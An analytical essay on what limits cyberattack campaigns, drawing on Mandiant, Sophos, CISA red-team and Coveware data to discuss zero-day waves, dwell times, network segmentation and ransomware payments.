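When a new flaw is found in widely used software, gangs suddenly have access to more victims but no more staff, which creates a natural experiment on which of the two limits them. If access is the limit, intrusions should jump, then fall as attackers run out of exposed victims. If staff are the limit, the total number of intrusions should barely change, because the people exploiting the new flaw have to drop other work.

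FIN11's campaigns seem to be limited by access. In 2025, a group probably linked to it attacked customers of Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and operations. Suspicious activity began on 10 July, and by 9 August the attackers were exploiting a zero-day, weeks before Oracle had a patch. In late September they sent extortion emails to executives at many organisations. They may have waited deliberately, because the emails would alert Oracle and any customers they hadn't yet reached. A similar wave of attacks in late 2024 relied on a flaw in a different company's file-transfer software. The group seems to work in bursts, each starting with a new flaw.

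Even this wave was a small part of the total. The Oracle campaign's malware was the family Mandiant saw most often in 2025, but it appeared in only about 3% of investigations. A new flaw can give one group many more victims in a year without much effect on the overall number of intrusions.

In the SAP cases Mandiant investigated, by contrast, the intruders installed backdoors and explored, but went no further. One suspected Chinese espionage group sent basic commands to backdoors that another group may have installed. As in the SolarWinds operation, intruders gained more footholds than anyone followed up, at least while Mandiant was watching. In a third wave, through Microsoft SharePoint in July 2025, most intruders stopped after gaining a foothold and doing some exploration, but one criminal group went on to deploy ransomware.

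Mandiant's accounts of these waves give dates and numbers of attacker groups but not victims per week, so they show the start of a wave better than its end. The main evidence about how waves end is the Golden Gate Institute panellist's account of ransomware spikes that stop within a couple of weeks as victims run out.

Patching alone is probably too slow to explain such a quick end. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws on an official US list of those known to be exploited. If owners patch at a steady rate, as in the model by Allodi and colleagues, about 80% of the vulnerable systems would still be open after two weeks. Owners surely patch faster during a well-publicised attack, but many will not have finished in two weeks.

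A shortage of staff doesn't explain a sudden end well either. Gangs with too few people would keep working through the remaining victims at a steady pace, so the wave would have a long tail. If the panellist's description is accurate, the gangs had enough people to reach most of the victims they wanted, and then needed another flaw. This suggests that access does limit opportunistic ransomware, though the evidence is one expert's account. Spies with unused backdoors have less need for new access.

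An AI system that finds flaws would therefore help mass attackers most, but each flaw would help them only until they ran out of exposed victims. A steady stream of new flaws would be more serious, because a new wave of attacks could start before the last one had ended. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reported in December 2026 that critical flaws and attacks by AI agents were creating more work for incident responders. Because both increased at the same time, we can't tell how much of the extra work came from easier access and how much from the labour that agents add.

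## How far does detection limit them, and what do dwell times show?

Attackers who have both people and a foothold can still fail if defenders find them in time. In the formula, detection lowers s, the share of intrusions that succeed. The usual measure of detection is dwell time, the number of days from the start of an intrusion to its discovery. The median in Mandiant's investigations fell from 416 days in the firm's first yearly report, in 2011, to 14 days in 2025. But dwell time also falls when attackers finish sooner, so it doesn't show how many intrusions defenders stop.

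### Mandiant's figures since 2011

An intrusion counts as detected once the victim learns of it from its own staff, an outsider such as a security company, or a ransom note from the attackers. Mandiant publishes the median dwell time, so a few intrusions that lasted for years barely affect the number.

| Period | Median dwell time | Share detected by the victim's own staff |
|---|---|---|
| First report (2011) | 416 days | 6% |
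| 2015 | 146 days | – |
| 2016 | 99 days | – |
| 2017 | 101 days | – |
| October 2019 to September 2020 | 24 days | 59% |
| October 2020 to December 2021 | 21 days | – |
| 2022 | 16 days | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% |

Nearly all of the fall in median dwell time came before 2021. The 2015 median was already far below the first one, though Bruneau (2016) still called it a long time in *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report*. When the median reached 24 days, Mandiant acknowledged in RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before* that the growth of ransomware had helped lower it, because victims tend to discover ransomware much earlier than other intrusions.

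Dwell time also rose slightly in 2017, before the recent rise, according to Computer Weekly's *Average attacker dwell time nearly six months for EMEA, study shows*. The median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa was 175 days that year. The reported medians also cover periods of different lengths. Mandiant's median of 21 days, announced by Kutscher (2022) in *M-Trends 2022*, covers 15 months.

### Who notices first

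In 2011, 94% of victims learned of the break-in from someone else. In 2025, victims' own staff found the first evidence in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Outsiders reported 34%, down from 43%. Attackers announced themselves in the other 14%, the same share that the 2024 figures imply, so the improvement came entirely from cases that outsiders would previously have reported. Staff found a higher share, 59%, in 2020.

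Victims tend to find out about an intrusion later when a third party tells them. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) reports a median dwell time for 2024 of 26 days when a third party told the victim, 10 days when the victim's staff noticed and 5 days when the attackers contacted the victim.

If staff find a larger share of intrusions, the overall median should therefore fall. In 2025 they also found intrusions slightly faster, with a median of about nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Yet the overall median rose by three days. The increase probably came from intrusions that staff did not find themselves, so it is weak evidence that companies' own security teams got worse.

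### A ransom note stops the clock

In Mandiant's ransomware cases from 2025, victims most often learned of the intrusion through a message from the attackers (44% of cases). Staff noticed it in 41%, and outsiders reported the remaining 15%.

Dwell time is really the result of a race:

dwell time = the smallest of D, O and R

Here D is the time the victim's staff would need to notice the intruder, O is the time until an outsider warns them, and R is the time until the attackers reveal themselves. Suppose a company's staff would need ten days to notice an intruder. If a gang reveals itself by locking the company's files after nine days, the dwell time is nine days. If a faster gang locks them after five days, the dwell time is five days, even though the staff are no quicker to notice intruders and the company has lost its files sooner.

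Mandiant (2024) thought the fall in median dwell time from 16 days in 2022 to 10 in 2023 was probably driven by a larger share of ransomware cases, 23% compared with 18% the year before. It also concluded that defenders had improved. Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024) jokes that detection improved because "the attacker helped a bit more". The regional figures support the ransomware explanation. The median in Asia-Pacific dropped from 33 days to 9, and ransomware made up a larger share of cases there than in any other region.

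Ransomware's larger share can't fully explain the drop in dwell time, because dwell time also fell within ransomware cases, from nine days to five. Nick Richard of Mandiant told TechTarget that dwell time had improved in every type of investigation (*Mandiant*, 2024). In 2023, staff who discovered a ransomware intrusion themselves took six days to do so, half as long as in 2022. Richard thought gangs were moving faster because they faced a greater risk of exposure.

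If he is right, detection limits gangs even when it comes too late to save a particular victim. A gang in a hurry has less time to look for valuable data or find the backups, so it may earn less from each intrusion. But gangs may instead have become faster because they had more practice and better tools, in which case shorter dwell times are bad news for defenders. We can't tell from the median dwell time which explanation is right.

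### How the mix of cases moves the median

Dwell time can also get worse while defenders get better. Here is an invented example with ten cases a year.

| | Criminal cases (days) | Espionage cases (days) | Criminal median | Espionage median | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13, 16 | 130, 150 | 8.5 | 140 | 10 |
| Year two | 5, 6, 7, 8, 12, 14 | 100, 110, 120, 130 | 7.5 | 115 | 13 |

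Defenders found both kinds of intruder sooner in year two, but the overall median rose from 10 to 13 days because there were fewer short cases. With ten cases each year, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth shortest, which were 9 and 11 days in year one and 12 and 14 days in year two.

Mandiant's cases changed in the same direction. Espionage groups rose from 8% of the groups it observed in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Ransomware's share of investigations fell from 23% in 2023 to 13% in 2025. Espionage cases had a median dwell time of 122 days, almost nine times the overall median.

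So did cases of North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for their government. They usually don't break in, because the company gives them access when it hires them. Their dwell time measures how long the employment fraud lasts, which in several cases was more than a year. Including them makes the median a less clear measure of how fast defenders spot a break-in.

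Mandiant links the rise to 14 days with these two categories, and also with intruders' growing skill at evading defences. A change in the mix could occur even if defenders were doing as well as before, whereas better evasion would mean they are doing worse against the same kinds of attacker. Comparing each group's median in both years would help to separate the two explanations.

### Intrusions missing from the statistics

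Dwell times are recorded only for intrusions that someone detects. The median therefore looks better than it should, and more thorough searching can make it look worse. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expected companies to go on finding traces of one Chinese-linked espionage campaign for at least two years. Each old intrusion they find adds a very long dwell time to that year's data.

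Dwell-time figures are biased in the other direction too. When security software blocks an intruder within minutes, the company has little reason to hire investigators, so the figures also omit many of the defenders' quickest successes.

The median also depends heavily on whose clients are in the sample. The security firm Trustwave reported a median of 49 days for 2016, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days* (2017). That was about half of Mandiant's 99 days for the same year.

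The gap was even wider in 2025. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security firm's study of 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, reports a median dwell time of three days. In 84% of these cases, the victim had fewer than 1,000 employees. Most victims were customers whose networks Sophos already monitored. The median was two days for those customers and five for organisations that called in its incident response team.

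Monitoring probably explains some of that difference, but companies that pay for it may also have better security in other ways, and Sophos sells the service. Sophos also left out cases it couldn't reconstruct clearly enough. If long intrusions were more likely to be left out because records were missing, the true median would be higher.

### Minutes to spread, days to notice

Breakout time, the time from the first foothold to the first lateral movement, is much shorter than any of these dwell times. CrowdStrike (2026), another security firm, puts the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. It describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data within four minutes of getting in.

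Few organisations can investigate an alert and shut out an intruder in 29 minutes, the average breakout time. Mandiant's figure of about nine days for detection by staff is more than 400 times as long. But breakout time can only be measured when an intruder spreads beyond the first machine, so the average reflects how fast successful intruders move, not how often defenders stop an intruder before that.

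Breakout also comes before the victim loses anything. In Sophos' cases, attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to try to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions on many company networks. They stole data about 79 hours after the attack started, and victims detected the attack 1.87 hours after the theft.

A typical victim therefore had around three days to act before the theft, and detected the intruder about two hours after it. Working two hours faster might not save most victims, because moving a lot of data out of a network is often conspicuous, and the theft itself may be what gives the intruder away. If so, defenders would have to notice something quieter to prevent the theft, such as the attempt on Active Directory days earlier. Sophos found that the time between that attempt and detection grew by 16% in a year.

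*M-Trends 2024* reports that Mandiant's red teams, which organisations hire to test their defences by attacking them, needed five to seven days on average to reach their objectives (Kutscher, 2024). The median dwell time Mandiant reported that year, 10 days, would have given them enough time.

Attackers gain further time by choosing when to act. In Sophos' cases, 88% of ransomware deployments took place outside business hours. The hours outside 8am to 6pm on weekdays make up about 70% of the week, so gangs deployed ransomware during business hours less than half as often as they would have by chance. The pattern was weaker for data theft, with 79% outside business hours. A company without night staff is therefore at a particular disadvantage against ransomware.

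Even a team that works around the clock has to decide which signals deserve attention. CrowdStrike's threat hunters get more than 14 million leads a day, which result in about 36,000 customer notifications a year, or one for roughly every 140,000 leads, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026). Software discards most of the leads, and a real intrusion has to get through that sorting before anyone responds to it.

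CrowdStrike attributes the faster breakouts in 2025 to AI. Sophos is more sceptical, having confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker among its cases that year. CrowdStrike has since started to count automated attacks as well as manual ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). Its statistics on intrusions up to June 2026 are therefore not directly comparable with those in earlier editions, and a sudden change could reflect the new method.

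### How often detection comes early enough

The share of attacks that defenders stop before the damage is a better measure than dwell time. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 2,158 organisations that ransomware attackers had hit in the previous year. These organisations stopped 41% of the attacks before the attackers encrypted any data. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks and demanded money without encrypting anything in another 2%.

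These numbers roughly show how much late detection limits ransomware. If defenders had failed to stop any of these attacks, the number of victims with encrypted data would have risen by about 73% (41 divided by 56), a substantial increase but less than a doubling.

In the same survey, the encryption rate fell from 76% in the 2023 edition to 50% in 2025, before rising to 56%. A fall in dwell time could come from attackers working faster, but this fall can't, because faster attackers should encrypt more networks. It's the best evidence here that defenders got better at stopping ransomware, and the latest rise suggests that they have since lost part of that gain.

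The survey is biased too, because it relies on what IT and security managers remember and are willing to report, and it leaves out many intrusions that defenders stopped early. A company that removes an intruder on the first day may never learn that the intruder planned to deploy ransomware, so it wouldn't count itself as a victim. Detection as a whole therefore probably prevents more than the 41% suggests.

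Detecting an attack often doesn't stop it. In the survey, 61% of victims reported that their firewall had identified the attack before the attackers deployed the ransomware. Half of these victims still had their data encrypted, compared with 71% of those whose firewall never identified the attack. More than half of the attacks that encrypted data had been identified beforehand.

Early warning seems to help, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because companies with well-configured firewalls may be better defended in general. A warning also doesn't guarantee a response. About 35% of victims blamed a lack of people to monitor their systems, and defenders have also missed alerts in red-team studies.

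One of Sophos' cases shows how an intruder can keep going after being detected. An attacker tricked several employees into giving up their logins, then used a hijacked account to send convincing messages to their colleagues. The company was slow to reset the stolen credentials. Nearly a week later, the attacker used another employee's account for a third round of phishing, which fooled more people. Responders stopped the attack before it did much harm, but it had affected more than a fifth of the staff.

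Dwell time would miss most of that delay because it only measures the time until detection. Trustwave's data had shown the same problem years earlier. The median dwell time in its data fell from 80.5 days in 2015 to 49 in 2016, but the time from intrusion to containment hardly changed.

### Devices that defenders can't see into

Security staff mostly find intruders through telemetry, the records that devices send them. On laptops and ordinary servers, endpoint detection and response (EDR) programs produce much of this telemetry. Many other machines can't run these programs, including firewalls, the gateways that let employees connect from home, and the systems that host a company's virtual machines. An intruder who stays on these devices can avoid most of the detection the company has paid for.

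*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of intrusions by suspected Chinese spies into American law firms, technology companies and their suppliers. The intruders placed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on devices that don't support EDR tools, and remained undetected for 393 days on average. Many organisations don't monitor these devices, and some don't have a full list of them.

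Companies often keep logs for only 90 days. If a company discovers an intrusion after 393 days, such logs are missing the first 303, including the break-in. This is why Yoder and colleagues often couldn't establish how the spies had got in. In several cases the backdoor was no longer on the machine, and investigators found it only in old backups.

Missing logs make late detection less useful. A company that doesn't know how an intruder got in can't be sure it has closed the way in. It also can't tell what the intruder took, and Mandiant warns that it may then have to assume the worst and tell its customers so. Mandiant recommends keeping network devices' administrative logs for at least a year. That would be a big improvement, but a year of logs still wouldn't reach back to the start of an average BRICKSTORM case.

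The gaps can also make measured dwell times too short. If the earliest surviving trace of an intruder is 90 days old, investigators may not be able to show that the intrusion began earlier. This bias is largest for the longest intrusions. It isn't a rare problem, since more than half of Mandiant's espionage cases lasted over 90 days.

Smaller companies can lose the evidence much faster. Missing logs were one of the most common problems in Sophos' cases, and the number of cases in which logs had expired doubled in a year. Some firewalls kept logs for only seven days by default, and others for only 24 hours. The median dwell time was three days, so a 24-hour log will usually no longer include the break-in by the time anyone looks. Sophos also found machines without protection in 29% of cases, although most machines can run it.

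### Where detection binds and where it only records the loss

Detection limits ransomware most clearly, because gangs need time inside the network to lock enough of it to demand a large ransom, and defenders can use that time to stop them. Defenders' success depends on their resources. Organisations with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped 46% of attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 34% for those with 100 to 250. Detection is therefore weakest among small businesses, which make up most of the gangs' victims.

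Detection more often comes too late to prevent data theft. A company that restores its locked files from a backup still can't take back stolen copies. Sophos' investigators confirmed data theft in half of their ransomware cases, and in some of their other cases gangs had stolen data before defenders blocked the encryption. The 41% of attacks that victims stopped therefore probably includes some in which the attackers still left with data they could sell or use for extortion.

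Victims may not always know that their data was stolen. In the survey, only 29% of those with encrypted data (16 out of 56) reported that the attackers had also stolen some. Sophos' investigators, working from a different sample, often couldn't tell whether a theft had taken place because firewall logs were missing, and a victim with the same gaps could easily assume that it hadn't.

The harm from espionage usually builds up over time. A company that discovers a spy after 122 days has lost four months of emails and documents, but it can still protect what it writes afterward. Late detection therefore limits espionage more than it limits a single theft, provided the company removes the intruder completely.

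The BRICKSTORM cases also suggest that detection works reasonably well on machines with good telemetry, since the attackers would otherwise have had little reason to build tools for devices without it. Detection has pushed them towards equipment that is harder to watch, and as long as companies leave so much of that equipment unmonitored, detection won't do much to reduce how many networks the attackers can spy on.

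## How far does the design of the victim's network limit them?

An undetected intruder still has to get from the first machine to something worth stealing or locking, and how hard that is depends on how the victim has set up its network. Network design affects s in the formula, as detection does, but it can stop an intruder even when no one is watching.

### What decides how far one foothold reaches

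On a "flat" network, every computer can connect to every other, so one infected laptop gives an intruder a possible route to everything. Segmentation divides the network into parts with firewalls between them, so that an office laptop, for example, can't contact the machines that run a water pump unless a firewall rule allows it.

How far an intruder can get depends as much on accounts as on connections. Privileged accounts can install software or change settings on many machines, so an intruder who hijacks one can do the same. Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the rights its owner's job requires, and administrators read their email from a separate, ordinary account. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) adds a second check, such as a code or a smart card, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in.

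Some systems need more protection than the rest. Management systems install software on thousands of computers from one place, so whoever controls the management system controls all of those computers. Active Directory, which manages accounts and permissions, is just as sensitive. Backups need to be isolated because a ransomware victim can restore its files without paying only if the intruder couldn't reach the copies.

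### What stopped the American government's testers

The most detailed public evidence on these choices comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has red teams attack American organisations' networks and publishes some of the results. CISA (2023) covers a large infrastructure operator, CISA (2024) a federal agency, and CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* another infrastructure operator. In August 2026 it published the results of two simultaneous tests, of a government services organisation and a water utility, that used nearly identical methods. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from the American water industry's centre for sharing security information, summarises both.

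| Organisation | What the testers took over | What they failed to reach | Did defenders notice unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, tested in 2022 | Directory, computers at several sites | Both of the sensitive systems they were aiming for | No |
| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | Directory, highly sensitive servers, a machine at a partner organisation | – | No |
| Second infrastructure operator | Directory, some sensitive systems | Industrial devices | Only after CISA reported the flaw it had used |
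| Government services organisation | Directory, sensitive systems, cloud email | – | No |
| Water utility | Directory, sensitive systems, cloud email | Control network | Yes, within minutes |

A dash means the published accounts mention no such target. The testers took control of the directory in all five networks, a result CISA calls "not unusual" in its work. Most of the barriers that held were ones that control of the directory did not let the testers bypass.

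At the operator tested in 2022, the testers had what looked like a working password for one of their two targets, but an MFA prompt blocked them. CISA considered their plan for the other target viable, but the three-month test ended before they could carry it out or look for a way around the MFA. Both targets were in separate networks, and their administrators worked from computers with their own firewalls.

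Separation worked better at the second operator. The testers reached a database of readings from the industrial devices and a screen for monitoring alarms, but never found a path to the devices themselves. They could still have tampered with data that the organisation uses to make decisions.

At the federal agency, the effective barrier was a separate set of accounts. The testers took over every server in the part of the network that ran the Solaris operating system, but this gave them no working logins for the Windows part, which they entered through a separate phishing email. CISA thought a patient intruder could probably have crossed over anyway, by guessing weak passwords or obtaining leaked ones.

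Little limited the intruders inside the Windows part of the network. Internal servers could connect to almost any other machine, and the most sensitive ones had no noticeable extra protection. A former employee had left behind a file of passwords for privileged accounts, and two of those passwords were more than eight years old.

Strong passwords helped in both infrastructure tests. The testers tried to crack the passwords of 610 service accounts (accounts that programs use) at the first operator and 115 at the second, and failed every time. According to CISA, this slowed their early movement at the first operator. But they found other routes, so how far they got depended on the network's weakest control. At the first operator, several ordinary users had administrator rights on important servers, and at the second, a shared drive contained unprotected login keys.

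### Missed alerts, and networks that are hard to clean

At the operator tested in 2022, the testers finished with 13 noisy actions meant to provoke a response. Ten got no response. After the other three, defenders isolated a machine, antivirus software deleted a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack.

In other tests, security software raised alerts but people did not act on them. The federal agency's software quarantined several of the testers' tools, but reviewing its alerts was not always part of the staff's daily routine. System administrators there also investigated the suspicious activity for weeks without the security team knowing. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that the government services organisation received thousands of false alarms. Its staff reviewed some alerts that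 the testers had caused, but they couldn't work out who owned the system and marked the alerts as false.

These failures are partly due to network design. CISA points out that if only a few accounts and machines may connect to a sensitive server, it has much less routine traffic, and abnormal behaviour is easier to see. Segmentation can therefore raise the chance of detecting intruders as well as block their routes through the network.

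Design also affects how much disruption it takes to remove an intruder. At the second infrastructure operator, defenders cut off much of the testers' access, leaving them with a foothold on only four machines. To go further, the defenders would have had to shut down a critical server, and hundreds of other systems with it. A company may hesitate to cause that much disruption even when it knows exactly where the intruder is.

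The water utility did best. Its staff isolated three infected computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, and later blocked an attempt to reach the network that controls its equipment. The machine guarding that network had no outgoing internet connection, so the testers' software couldn't run there, and defenders quarantined the machine. WaterISAC attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and giving its defenders the authority to act fast, rather than to a bigger budget.

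That success did not extend to the cloud, where the testers gained access to every employee's email. Neither organisation in the 2026 tests had mature procedures for cancelling the tokens that keep a user logged in, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity*. An intruder could therefore keep reading email after defenders had removed them from the office network.

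### The same weaknesses in British finance

Five networks are a small sample, but tests of British financial firms found similar problems. Under the CBEST programme, regulators have specialists imitate state hackers, criminal gangs and malicious insiders by attacking the live systems of important banks, insurers and other financial institutions. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 of these tests.

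The weaknesses the testers exploited included poor separation between critical systems, and between the systems used to test new software and those customers rely on. Some firms gave administrators and programs more rights than they needed. At others, employees kept passwords in spreadsheets or on open shared drives. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling, which undermines MFA because a caller who gets an employee's login reset may not need to defeat it.

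Regulated financial firms presumably spend more on security than most companies do, yet they still have these basic problems. But the review doesn't report how many firms had each weakness or how many testers reached their final targets. It counts 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test, without linking them to particular weaknesses.

The review also includes advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reports that segmentation has helped against Volt Typhoon. This group targets American infrastructure and tries to avoid notice by using tools already on a victim's network. The NCSC gives no figures, but its claim is at least about a real attacker.

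### If the testers nearly always win

A sceptic could object that red teams nearly always get in and take over, so their reports can't show what limits real attackers. If red teams take over well-defended and badly defended networks alike, the design would seem to make no difference.

The testers needed help with some of those wins. After the water utility contained the first break-in, its staff gave the testers a new foothold so the exercise could continue. The second infrastructure operator's defenders eventually agreed to stop blocking the testers and only watch them. A real intruder would have had to start again at the utility, and might have lost the last four machines at the operator. Both organizations did end up "fully compromised", but a criminal would have found that harder to achieve.

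At the operator tested in 2022, the testers found nothing easy to exploit among more than three million internet addresses and had to use tailored emails. At the second operator, phishing failed because of a security product the testers didn't know about, and they later spent "significant time and resources" re-establishing access that defenders had cut off. They took control of the directory about two weeks after gaining their first foothold, but never reached the industrial devices in the roughly three-month test.

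Such delays matter more to a gang than to a red team, because a gang with a few skilled people can drop a difficult victim and try an easier one, while a red team has to stay with one organisation. In Herley's terms, each obstacle raises the cost C of an attack, and some victims stop being worth attacking long before their networks become impossible to break into. Design can therefore prevent attacks on a network that a determined red team would eventually take over.

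This reply is weaker for espionage, because spies who stay in networks for more than a year would not have run out of time after three months. The reply also depends on why an obstacle takes time. Automation could speed up a search through thousands of files for a password, but it would not create a path to a network that has none. CISA's advisories rarely give the hours spent on each obstacle, so they can't show how much of the testers' delay automation would remove.

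### Do organisations with better controls suffer less?

Evidence from real attacks avoids the artificial conditions of a test, but it has a selection problem, because organisations that adopt good controls differ from others in many ways. One example is the British certificate Cyber Essentials, which requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user accounts and protection against malware. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the scheme's designers had in mind attacks from the internet that use publicly known tools.

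The NCSC cites data showing that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. The data come from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the British technology ministry (DSIT), cites 2022 data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified holders of the same policy.

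Certified organisations are unusual, though. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held the certificate in early 2024. In DSIT's surveys, certified organisations rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among those that had never been certified. They also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. If so, the certificate itself changed little, although the controls may still have worked.

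Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. If the controls had no effect, uncertified organisations would have to be five times as likely to claim for other reasons to produce an 80% gap, and 12.5 times as likely to produce a 92% gap. Organisations also certify for reasons other than caution. The most common main reason, given by 35%, was that government contracts required it. The controls probably prevent some claims, but the true effect is likely to be smaller than the headline figures.

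Research on individual controls mostly supports measures that keep intruders out. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies of how well different controls work. Managing the attack surface (tracking the systems that outsiders can reach and reducing their number) consistently ranked first, and fast patching second. Selection may explain part of both rankings, because a company with few exposed systems may just be small, and one that patches quickly probably has an IT department that is well run in other respects.

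Selection effects can also make good controls look useless. A bank spends more on security than a bakery but attracts more capable attackers, so a simple comparison might suggest that security spending causes break-ins. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical relationships between security and harm produce spurious results of this kind, and they propose a causal model instead.

In the formula, fewer exposed systems and faster patching lower A, the supply of footholds, more than they lower s. Cyber Essentials affects both, and insurance claims can't show which of its five controls were effective. The case for segmentation and limits on privileged accounts therefore depends more on the red-team tests and on how attackers have responded to better defences.

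### How attackers work around good design

Mandiant reports that ransomware groups in 2025 systematically attacked their victims' ability to recover, which it calls "recovery denial". Criminals using Akira, Qilin and other ransomware targeted backups, the identity services that control logins, and the systems that manage virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many of them. A gang that encrypts the storage holding these machines can disable them all at once without getting past the security software on each one.

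A victim that loses its backups has to pay the ransom or rebuild its systems from scratch. The gangs' extra effort to destroy backups suggests that backups had been helping victims avoid paying. But having a backup is not enough if administrators log in to the backup system through the company's main directory. An intruder who controls the directory can then delete the backups too, and CISA's testers gained that control every time.

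Mandiant therefore advises companies to separate backups from the main directory, use storage that nobody can alter, and restrict access to virtualisation systems as tightly as possible. These measures directly address what the gangs are doing, but Mandiant doesn't compare victims that had taken them with victims that hadn't.

Data thieves can sometimes avoid the victim's network. Mandiant describes attackers who broke into online software suppliers, stole digital keys, and used them to take data from the suppliers' customers. A customer's internal firewalls don't prevent this kind of theft. CISA's testers exploited similar trust between organisations when they moved from the federal agency to a partner's network.

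Spies can also get around segmentation by targeting network devices, some of which can record the traffic passing through them, including unencrypted passwords. An intruder on such a device can gather intelligence without moving on to the computers and servers that the company has separated. Against that kind of spying, encrypting the traffic and protecting the device itself matter more than separating the machines behind it.

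## What limits a campaign after the break-in succeeds?

Intruders who get past the defenders and the network's design have only copied files or locked machines, which are worth nothing until a victim pays or an intelligence service uses them. In the formula, M is the limit on this last step. Public data on this limit is fairly good for extortion, because ransoms paid in cryptocurrency leave a trail and firms that negotiate for victims publish their results.

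### From stolen files to money

An extortion gang first needs something its victim would pay to protect, and mass theft often doesn't provide it. In 2024 the CL0P gang stole data from several hundred organisations through Cleo's file-transfer software. Much of it wasn't very sensitive, according to *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) by Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion. Veeam, Coveware's parent company, warns in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) that attackers working alone may misjudge the value of the data they hold. AI can help sort stolen files, but a gang can also avoid the problem by choosing victims whose files are obviously sensitive. In 2026 the Silent Ransom Group targeted law firms, sometimes sending people into their offices posing as IT staff.

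Then someone has to negotiate the ransom. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of a leaked database from the LockBit ransomware gang, found that more than a hundred negotiation chats followed a de facto playbook, so much of this work is probably routine, but it still needs people. In a January 2020 case described in Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), the attackers disappeared for weeks, then said a virus had made their whole team sick. Coveware thought this was a bad excuse at the time, but now thinks the attackers may have had early cases of COVID-19.

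After a break-in, the hardest part is getting the victim to pay. A company that buys a key to unlock its files can test the key immediately, although some of LockBit's victims paid and never recovered their data. If a company pays to have stolen files deleted, nobody can check that they were, and the company keeps any legal duty to report the theft. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of Coveware's clients whose data had been stolen but not encrypted paid, compared with 19% of all its clients.

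Finally, the gang has to launder the money. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by the US Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, found that victims made 97% of reported payments in Bitcoin. Gangs mostly collected the money in wallets that no company controls, then used cryptocurrency exchanges to launder it. Laundering capacity seems plentiful. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Known ransoms that year came to about 1% of that amount.

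### Have more victims meant more revenue?

Ransom revenue did not rise with the number of claimed victims in 2025. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) traced $820 million in ransoms for the year, 8% less than the $892 million for 2024, while the number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by 50%. The 2025 total will probably grow as Chainalysis identifies more payments. The estimate for 2024 started at $813 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, so revenue was roughly flat rather than falling.

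Fewer victims paid, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's payment rate as 63.8% for 2024 and 28.8% for 2025. If that rate is payments divided by claimed victims, the number of payments fell by about a third.

The number of claimed victims is a poor measure of attacks, though. Gangs sometimes repost old victims or copy each other's. They also use these websites mainly to punish victims who refuse to pay, so the lists can grow just because fewer victims pay. Coveware's average payment rate fell from about 30% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. If gangs listed only those who refused, that change alone would lengthen the lists by 9%, much less than 50%. Attacks probably did increase, but nobody knows by how much.

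Coveware's own cases show how much payments vary from quarter to quarter. The amounts for the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the changes Coveware reported later.

| Quarter | Share of clients that paid | Median payment | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 20% | $325,000 | $591,988 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | about $300,000 | about $681,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $150,000 | $1,880,612 |
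| Q3 2026 | just over 20% | $400,000 | $1,025,278 |

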